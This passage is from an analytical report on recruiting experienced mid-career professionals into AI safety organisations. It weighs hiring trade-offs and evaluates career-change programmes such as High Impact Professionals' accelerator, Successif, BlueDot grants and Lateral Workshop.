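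A critic who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks were enough without a lot of individual mentoring. People in the field disagree deeply about how AI will develop and what to do about it. A newcomer can learn a few bullet points about each view and wrongly believe they understand it, a mistake the critic admitted making. This may not matter for an accountant who is happy to stay in that role. But if a manager never learns the strategy, the employer has to either limit the manager's promotion or let them make decisions they don't understand.

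Zurek sides with the critic on field-builders, the people who recruit, train and place others. Field-builders have to judge which skills the field will need next, and Zurek thinks neither another profession nor a reading group can teach them that. Zurek also wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety, apart from EA's own organisers. When a commenter doubted this, Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles don't include field-building. Another commenter still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental movement, where one organisation, the Sierra Club, is about 130 years old and has around four million members. That objection seems sound, because an employer could start by contacting the organisations where experienced field-builders work.

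The two sides are partly applying different standards. A newcomer could plausibly learn enough in weeks to run a budget or a hiring round, but is much less likely to learn enough in that time to decide which research deserves money. Many senior jobs involve both. Employers could test the claim that outsiders learn quickly by comparing outside and inside hires after a year in the same kind of post. Without that comparison, the successful outside hire shows that rapid learning is possible, but not that it is common.

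### Experience or alignment

Context is different from mission alignment, which is how far a candidate shares an organisation's goals and view of the risks. A commenter on Marais described alignment as "not just understanding but actually believing". Organisations filling senior operations posts usually want both alignment and experience, but according to Zurek most available candidates are either aligned juniors or unaligned seniors.

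The choice between a junior and a senior candidate depends on what the senior one lacks. A junior candidate needs years to gain experience, while a senior one who lacks only context on AI safety can probably catch up sooner. That difference matters a lot to an employer who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Further reading may not change the mind of a senior candidate who doesn't believe the risks are serious. Employers who test for vocabulary may mistake missing context for disbelief.

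Some participants in the generalist study put alignment with the mission first, because a lack of commitment is hard to fix after hiring. Others put competence first, arguing that people willing to accept the field's salaries have already shown commitment. That argument works only where pay is low, which isn't true of every role. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (2026) advertised a headhunter job in London at £84,000 to £109,000 and didn't require recruiting experience.

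An AI governance grantmaker gave Zurek three reasons for hiring young people as grantmakers:

- An experienced AI safety professional would often have to give up more valuable work.
- Experienced outsiders don't always turn out well, and qualities such as alignment and initiative don't depend on experience.
- Policy advocacy teaches less than people assume, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions reduced the risk.

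The first reason is not an objection to hiring outsiders. The third also counts against young recruits. If feedback is so poor that ten years of advocacy teach little, a grantmaker who is further from the work won't learn much on the job either. Advocates may at least learn how institutions operate, which Teichman's interviewees considered hard to learn any other way. The second reason is the most persuasive, but it rests on the grantmaker's impression of past hires. Zurek notes that the grantmaker also entered grantmaking early in their career.

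Another argument is that most projects need only a few senior managers. *Thoughts on being overqualified for EA positions* responds to a version of it: a business running a similar project would not pay for senior staff, because they would cost more than they added, so EA organisations shouldn't either. It replies that skilled people can almost always do a job faster or with fewer mistakes, which is true but doesn't show that the improvement is worth the extra salary.

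EA leaders seem to value senior hires much more than junior ones. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from EA's core community-building organisations, and received seven responses from other organisations. The median forum respondent valued a senior hire four to five times as much as a junior one, which is probably a bigger gap than in their salaries. Leadership and strategy ranked highest among the skills to recruit for, at 6.8 out of 7. However, the survey covered EA as a whole, and some respondents found the questions about the value of a hire too difficult.

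The number of managers a field needs also depends on how its staff are divided among organisations. For example, 1,000 people need ten directors and ten heads of operations if they work in ten large organisations, but 50 of each if they work in 50 organisations of 20. AI safety has many small organisations. If many of them grow past 20 staff at about the same time, the field could run short of managers even though each needs only one or two. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* recommends treating management as a skill in its own right, by finding people who have it, wherever they work, and then checking that they share the organisation's ethics.

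### Hundreds of applicants for one post

Applicants have good reason to find talk of a shortage strange. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) reports applying for about 25 jobs in EA since January. Most drew 300 to 400 applicants, and one drew more than 1,200. *Hiring Specialist*, a job advert from the AI governance institute GovAI, gives finding the best 30 people among 15,000 applications as an example of the work. Many applications are junk, but even if 800 of the 1,200 were, as one commenter guessed, 400 people would remain.

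Perhaps most applicants have the wrong skills. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, wrote in reply to Nick's *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) that applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the context or the particular skills for the job. One of Ball's commenters knew tens or hundreds of people they would gladly hire as researchers, but had much more trouble finding people who could develop and carry out a strategy on their own.

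The most concrete figures come from animal advocacy. A recruiter there told Ball that employers had re-advertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, against 2.5% of other jobs. This suggests that high-impact jobs were harder to fill, but the recruiter defined "high-impact" partly by whether the skills were scarce, so some of the difference follows from the definition.

Poor selection could also leave posts empty. One commenter compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admissions test. Even that carefully designed test has too much measurement error to identify the best student in a large, able group, and most employers' tests are probably less reliable. Random error would usually lead to hiring the wrong person, but a long process can reject everyone. For example, if five suitable people apply and each of eight stages has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting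 a suitable person, each candidate has a 17% chance of getting through (0.8 to the power of 8), and there is a 40% chance that none does. With four stages, that falls to 7%, though more unsuitable people would also get through.

This kind of caution is expensive if the forum's leaders are right about what hires are worth. On average, they put the loss from hiring their second choice for a senior post at about $455,000, and the loss from leaving it empty at $1.45 million. By these estimates, an employer who turns down a good second candidate to wait for a perfect one risks the larger loss.

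A lack of funded posts probably explains why many junior researchers, and people in other parts of EA, face long queues for jobs. But interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported that advertised jobs stay open for months, which a lack of funded posts doesn't explain. Grants for technical AI safety have also been growing quickly, although a shortage of grantmakers can keep that money from reaching organisations that would hire.

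Barnes's other explanation was that an organisation may have useful work for more people but nobody to manage them. Nick replied that this would be a shortage of managers, and that funders should pay for middle management, onboarding and training. He contrasted EA with technology companies during the pandemic, which hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. The comparison is a little unfair, because a large company can survive a bad hire more easily than a team of ten. But his conclusion follows, and it agrees with what MATS heard about supervisors. The shortage of senior people largely explains the queue for junior research posts. For operations and leadership posts, the skills employers want and the way they test for them probably matter more.

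Hiring figures from summer 2026 suggest that employers are also failing to find some suitable people. De Santis reported that 80,000 Hours' headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and that hiring managers had contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as usual. The figures don't separate senior posts from junior ones. About half the people hired for the jobs the headhunters work on were never in their database of more than 16,000 candidates.

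## Programmes and proposals for bringing experienced people in

HIP has published more than similar organisations about how it helps experienced people change careers and how many of them do. It began by helping professionals raise money at their companies, then concluded that moving skilled people into better jobs would do more good. HIP says it launched two programmes in 2023 to test that idea. The Impact Accelerator Program is a free six-week online course for mid-career and senior professionals. The Talent Directory is a database of candidates that employers can search.

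### How HIP's accelerator works

The latest call for applicants from High Impact Professionals (HIP), *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, is for people who are sympathetic to EA and don't yet work at a high-impact organisation. Applicants complete a test task, which staff mark without seeing names, according to HIP's *Claudifying Program Operations at HIP*. HIP selects strictly because it suspects that admitting weaker applicants would drive away the strongest. Only 1.5% of participants dropped out in 2025, which fits that suspicion but could also mean that HIP picks conscientious people.

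Participants spend two to three hours a week reading and planning on their own, and an hour and a half in a video session with a small group, for a total of 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks. In the first session they talk in pairs. From the second week, one member at a time takes the "hot seat" and describes the biggest thing stopping them from changing careers, and the others suggest ideas and next steps. HIP also prompts everyone each week to book a call with another participant. By the end, each person should have written a plan and started on it. The groups meet again one and two months later, and HIP surveys participants at six months and sends reminders every six months after that.

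HIP lets people keep their jobs at the start, so a parent with a mortgage can find out whether a suitable job exists while still drawing a salary. The course addresses the isolation, uncertainty and lack of structure that Friedrich listed as barriers. It does less about unfamiliarity with AI safety, because it has to serve people interested in every cause.

Volunteers lead almost all the groups, so HIP could run everything in 2024 and 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It has since grown to five people and plans to reach about 14. HIP said in its autumn 2026 job adverts that selecting participants is the step that limits how many people it can help. In 2025 it also piloted a self-guided version of the course, which had no confirmed career changes when HIP first reported on it, though that was early.

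By the time of a 2025 memo from HIP, the Talent Directory held more than 4,000 profiles and had led to 22 confirmed hires. That is about one confirmed hire for every 180 profiles, although HIP often doesn't hear about hires. The directory's most promising feature may be its list of more than 200 "Top Candidates", mostly finalists whom about 40 organisations had assessed but not hired. Other employers can benefit from those assessments.

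### What the results show

The share of accelerator participants who have changed careers has fallen as the programme has grown. The figures below come, in date order, from *Winter 2025 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals*, High Impact Professionals' funding appeal *Impact Accelerator Program*, its *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* and the latest call.

| Date of count | Rounds included | Participants | Changed careers | Share |
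|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | First three | 95 | 26 | 27% |
| Early 2025 | First four | 143 | 38 | 27% |
| May 2026 | First seven | 359 | 79 | 22% |
| September 2026 | First nine | 569 | 97 | 17% |

Some of the fall is probably due to timing. HIP expects most career changes to come in the months after a round, and the round that began in July 2026 had ended only weeks before the last count. But larger rounds may also have brought in people who find it harder to change careers. Comparing every round a year after it ended would help separate these explanations.

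Counts for the same year also differ. In its summary of 2024, HIP reported 36 career changes and 122 accelerator participants, while the 2025 memo gave 43 changes among 130 participants. Later career changes may explain the higher number of changes, but not the eight extra participants. When HIP reviewed its 2025 results, it removed a small number of changes that had never happened. By autumn 2026, it put its total at more than 140 changes across all its work. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* repeats an earlier total of 88. This isn't independent confirmation, because Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate 10% of income, doesn't evaluate individual charities.

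The totals don't show how many people went into AI safety. HIP also covers global health and animal welfare, and of the four destinations it names in its calls, only MATS specialises in AI safety. If a quarter of the 97 went into AI safety, a share chosen for illustration, the accelerator has supplied about 24 people in three years. In one AI case that HIP describes in detail, the participant had already worked in the field and then spent three years concentrating on meditation. The course helped this person resume their job search and become a contractor for Utah's AI policy office. That is a useful result, but it isn't much evidence that the course helps people who are new to the field.

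HIP also decides for itself which jobs are high-impact. In a comment on the funding appeal, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda called an early result of 16 changes among 49 participants extremely impressive, but asked what "high-impact" meant. Friedrich offered to discuss it with him.

To estimate the value of a career change, HIP starts with the role's impact per year and makes two adjustments for what would have happened otherwise. It counts 2.5 years of impact, or the length of the contract if that is shorter. As a formula:

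impact = *V* × *i* × *p* × *T*

*V* is the annual value of the role and *T* is the number of years. The individual adjustment, *i*, is presumably the share of that value the employer would have lost by hiring someone else. The programme adjustment, *p*, is presumably the chance that the person wouldn't have made the change without HIP. Suppose a role is worth $150,000 a year and *T* is 2.5. If the next candidate would have achieved 70% as much (so *i* is 0.3) and *p* is 0.4, the change is worth 150,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 2.5 = $45,000. If *p* is really 0.1, it is worth $11,250.

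HIP estimated its 2025 impact at $2.5 million, from more than 50 career changes and about 70 giving pledges, with a multiplier of 16.2. If the multiplier is impact divided by spending, HIP spent about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per career change. HIP attributes about a tenth of its impact to pledges, so if its values for *p* were four times too high, the multiplier would fall to about 5. That would still be a good return, although the spending figure presumably leaves out the volunteers' time.

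The main weakness is that nobody has measured *p*. HIP chooses able, motivated people who already want to change careers, and some of them would have done so without its help. Without a comparison group, a count of career changes can't show how many happened because of HIP. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for a year or two.

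A count also can't show whether a participant took a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. Tony Gao made a similar point under the funding appeal, asking whether HIP was subsidising something already in oversupply if more people want high-impact jobs than there are jobs. Friedrich replied that the best candidate for a senior post is often much stronger than the next, and that participants also start organisations, join boards and advise others. Her first answer is convincing for senior posts that employers struggle to fill, but less so for jobs with several good finalists.

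### Advice, grants and short events

Other programmes differ from HIP's most obviously in how much participants have to give up. Successif gives individual advice. BlueDot pays people to work full-time on changing careers, on terms set out in its *Career Transition Grants*. Generator Residency's *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer* describes Praxis and Lateral Workshop, short events organised by members of the residency.

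| Programme | Audience | Cost to the participant | Published figures | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP's accelerator | Mid-career and senior professionals, all causes | About four hours a week for six weeks | 97 career changes among 569 participants | Current round ends 6 December; next in 2027 |
| Successif | People with five or more years' experience, mainly interested in AI | Time for a series of calls | Over 400 sessions with more than 200 people | Offering advice |
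| BlueDot grants | People ready to move into AI safety or biosecurity | All other work, including part-time jobs | $5.3 million across 84 grants | Open |
| Praxis | Champion debaters, by invitation | A weekend and some reading | 40 debaters expected | One event, in August |
| Lateral Workshop | Experienced professionals | Three days in Berkeley, with funding | Over 700 applications | First event set for September; taking expressions of interest |

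Only HIP's figure counts career changes. The others count advice given, money awarded or people interested, so they can't show which programme works best.

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder. It reports that 44 of its first 102 advisees were interested in global health and 38 in AI safety, and that some named more than one cause. It later reserved most of its individual advice for people moving into AI, according to its *Join Our AI Program*, so more of its clients than of HIP's are probably heading for AI safety. In 2026, Lateral Workshop listed Successif, HIP, SteadRise and Consultants for Impact among the services available to experienced people. The number of sessions comes from Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*.

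Successif's advisers start from what a person does unusually well. For example, they may recommend an ordinary auditing job first, so that the person is a stronger candidate when an AI auditing job opens. This makes sense for someone who has no suitable vacancy to apply for, but is less attractive to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. One commenter on Successif's introduction had worked at places that offered management coaching, and had seen clients who felt much improved but were not demonstrably better managers. Successif would need to track how its advisees do in their jobs to find out whether the same is true of its advice.

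BlueDot's grants address the financial barrier most directly. They range from $20,000 to $200,000 and average about $63,000. Applicants don't need a background in AI safety, but they do need to show that they have already started moving into the field, for example through research or organising, or that they have done comparable work elsewhere. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot usually decides within two weeks. But recipients have to leave their jobs, and a grant doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. A grant could have paid Iftode's nanny for a while, but she would still have risked having no job when it ended. BlueDot also can't send money to some countries, including India and China. Coefficient Giving funds career changes too, and in May 2026 it and BlueDot began several weeks of assessing applications jointly.

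The organisers of Praxis searched competition results for the best debaters of the past two decades, invited them to two days of talks and discussions, and then helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. People could not apply to attend. The guests included national champions from 2009 to 2026, so some were well into their careers and others had barely begun. Praxis is therefore more a test of recruiting by invitation than of recruiting people in mid-career.

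Lateral Workshop is aimed at experienced people. The organisers expanded the event but still rejected most applicants, including some top candidates they had no room for, as Jacob wrote in *Lateral Workshop Applications*. Tracking both those candidates and the attendees would provide the kind of comparison that HIP lacks. BlueDot tried a similar format in *Context Week*, a four-day residential experiment for 24 people that ended on 3 September 2026. Participants read primary sources and debated assigned positions, which seems a good way to learn the field's disagreements quickly.

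80,000 Hours serves mid-career people mainly through the advice, job board and headhunting that it offers everyone. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that it had restarted headhunting and narrowed its main focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Experienced people interested in other causes may find HIP or the Centre for Effective Altruism's bootcamp more useful.

### Proposals for new routes

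*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) proposes combining several of these approaches. Organisers would identify people with strong records, such as physicists or communications specialists, and invite them to a workshop like Praxis. Those who wanted to change careers would receive a grant like BlueDot's, then be matched with advisers or a co-founder who already knew AI safety.

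Each step removes a different barrier. The invitation reaches people who would never have found the field on their own, the grant replaces their income, and the co-founder supplies the context they lack. By the proposal's estimate, newcomers could learn enough from about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. It also advises organisers to cover many topics and leave out the field's internal disputes, since motivated people will look into those later. One commenter agreed that a short event should mainly spark interest, but thought most people need help to understand views very different from their own.

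Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 people attend a workshop, five take a grant of BlueDot's average size and two end up in lasting jobs. The grants cost about $315,000, or $158,000 per job, before the cost of the event. EA leaders put the average loss from an empty senior post at $1.45 million, so the spending would be worthwhile if the two recruits filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, but not if they displaced candidates nearly as good.

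Founder-matching is the weakest step. Starting an organisation is riskier than taking a job, so it suits people with savings better than people with dependants. Founder-matching also creates more small organisations, each of which needs a manager and a funder.

The same commenter suspected that the difficulty of entering AI safety might be useful because it selects for committed people. The commenter acknowledged that family obligations would stop some people however much they cared, but still thought the field undervalued tests of commitment. Organisers can't easily tell before a workshop who shares the field's values. The commenter allowed that if AI will soon be able to improve itself rapidly, the field might choose to grow fast even if this somewhat weakened its culture, but thought it should make that choice consciously.

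Resigning for a three-month fellowship, like attending retreats, is a poor test of commitment because it is much harder for parents. A test task followed by six weeks of evening work also demands effort, but most people can fit it around a job. HIP's low drop-out rate suggests that this kind of test selects people who will finish a course, though it can't show that they would stay in a worse-paid job for years.

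Separate events and brands would help people who feel out of place among 20-somethings. For example, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* is part of a series of meetups and co-working sessions in London for mid-career professionals. The School for Moral Ambition recruits career changers under its own name. It had more than 2,800 sign-ups for its career programmes by December 2025, according to its *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025). This suggests that a different brand can attract many people, though signing up does not mean that someone has changed jobs.

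Newcomers at an event risk meeting mostly each other. AI safety organisations often hire through people they know, so an event without any of those people won't lead to many jobs. Lateral Workshop sensibly plans to bring in people already working in the field.

Jackman's February 2026 proposal addresses a different problem, that experienced people don't know which organisations could use them. His platform, Escape the City, has had more than 500,000 users. He suggested an AI tool that would compare a user's CV with open jobs and explain in plain language why a job matters and how their experience applies. In a comment on the post, a co-director of EA Netherlands asked why he didn't add EA ideas to his existing service. Jackman answered that the platform depends on paid job adverts, which makes it awkward to promote more unpaid ones. The head of 80,000 Hours' career services team said they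 were building similar prototypes and would welcome competition.

One job seeker thought another tool would add nothing, because the real shortage was of funded permanent posts. This person wanted regular figures on how many people EA organisations employ, how many leave and how many posts open up. The criticism is partly right. If 1% of Escape the City's users applied for the same jobs, employers would have 5,000 more applicants to assess. A matching tool would help only if it sent each employer a few good candidates, and it wouldn't give those candidates the context that many employers want. The figures would be cheaper to produce than a tool and would help people decide whether to try at all.

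### Changing how organisations hire

Other proposals would change what employers do. Interviewees in the 2026 study of people entering AI safety suggested shared competency frameworks, which describe what someone in a given job should be able to do. A framework for heads of operations, for example, could help a young interviewer who has never done the job to ask better questions. It could also match the field's job titles to ones that outsiders recognise. It wouldn't help an employer who really needs years of AI safety experience, but it would make that requirement explicit.

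Useful feedback would help applicants tell whether they were rejected for a missing skill, bad luck or poor presentation. Writing to every applicant takes time, but at least one organisation has tried sending general feedback to applicants grouped by the stage at which it rejected them. Jacob's post for people whom Lateral Workshop had turned down is another low-effort version. A technology professional in the study recommended making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, as large technology companies do. That would shorten hiring for well-defined jobs, but it is riskier for leadership posts if Friedrich is right that the best candidate is often far better than the second.

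Joint assessment would reduce the largest waste, the hours applicants spend proving the same skills to one employer after another. One interviewee's model was the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former route into the US civil service. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and communicate. Every federal agency recognised a pass, and successful candidates had two paid years to find out whether they and the government suited each other.

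The fellowship was for people who had recently finished a graduate degree, so it would need adapting for 45-year-olds. It also served a single employer, while AI safety has many small ones with different needs. HIP, Coefficient Giving and the recruitment firm Good Structures have discussed a common application for EA organisations. Friedrich reported that they concluded it would be extremely hard to do well, because employers look for such different things, even in operations staff.

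Organisations also have only a modest incentive to pool recruitment. Abraham Rowe of Good Structures found about 20 that were willing to do so for at least some roles, and estimated that they would save 500 to 1,350 hours of work a year in total, or 25 to 68 hours each. In return, they would give up some control over hiring. Applicants would probably save far more time, but they don't decide how organisations hire.

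Employers can share results more easily than they can share decisions. In summer 2026, the field-building organisation Kairos was piloting Talent Commons, a directory where organisations pool information about applicants and participants who consent. MATS and the research centre Constellation are working on the pilot. Because the information comes from AI safety programmes and hiring rounds, the directory could make insiders even easier to find. Adding the finalists from HIP's directory and the strong candidates whom Lateral Workshop had no room for would increase the number of experienced outsiders in it.
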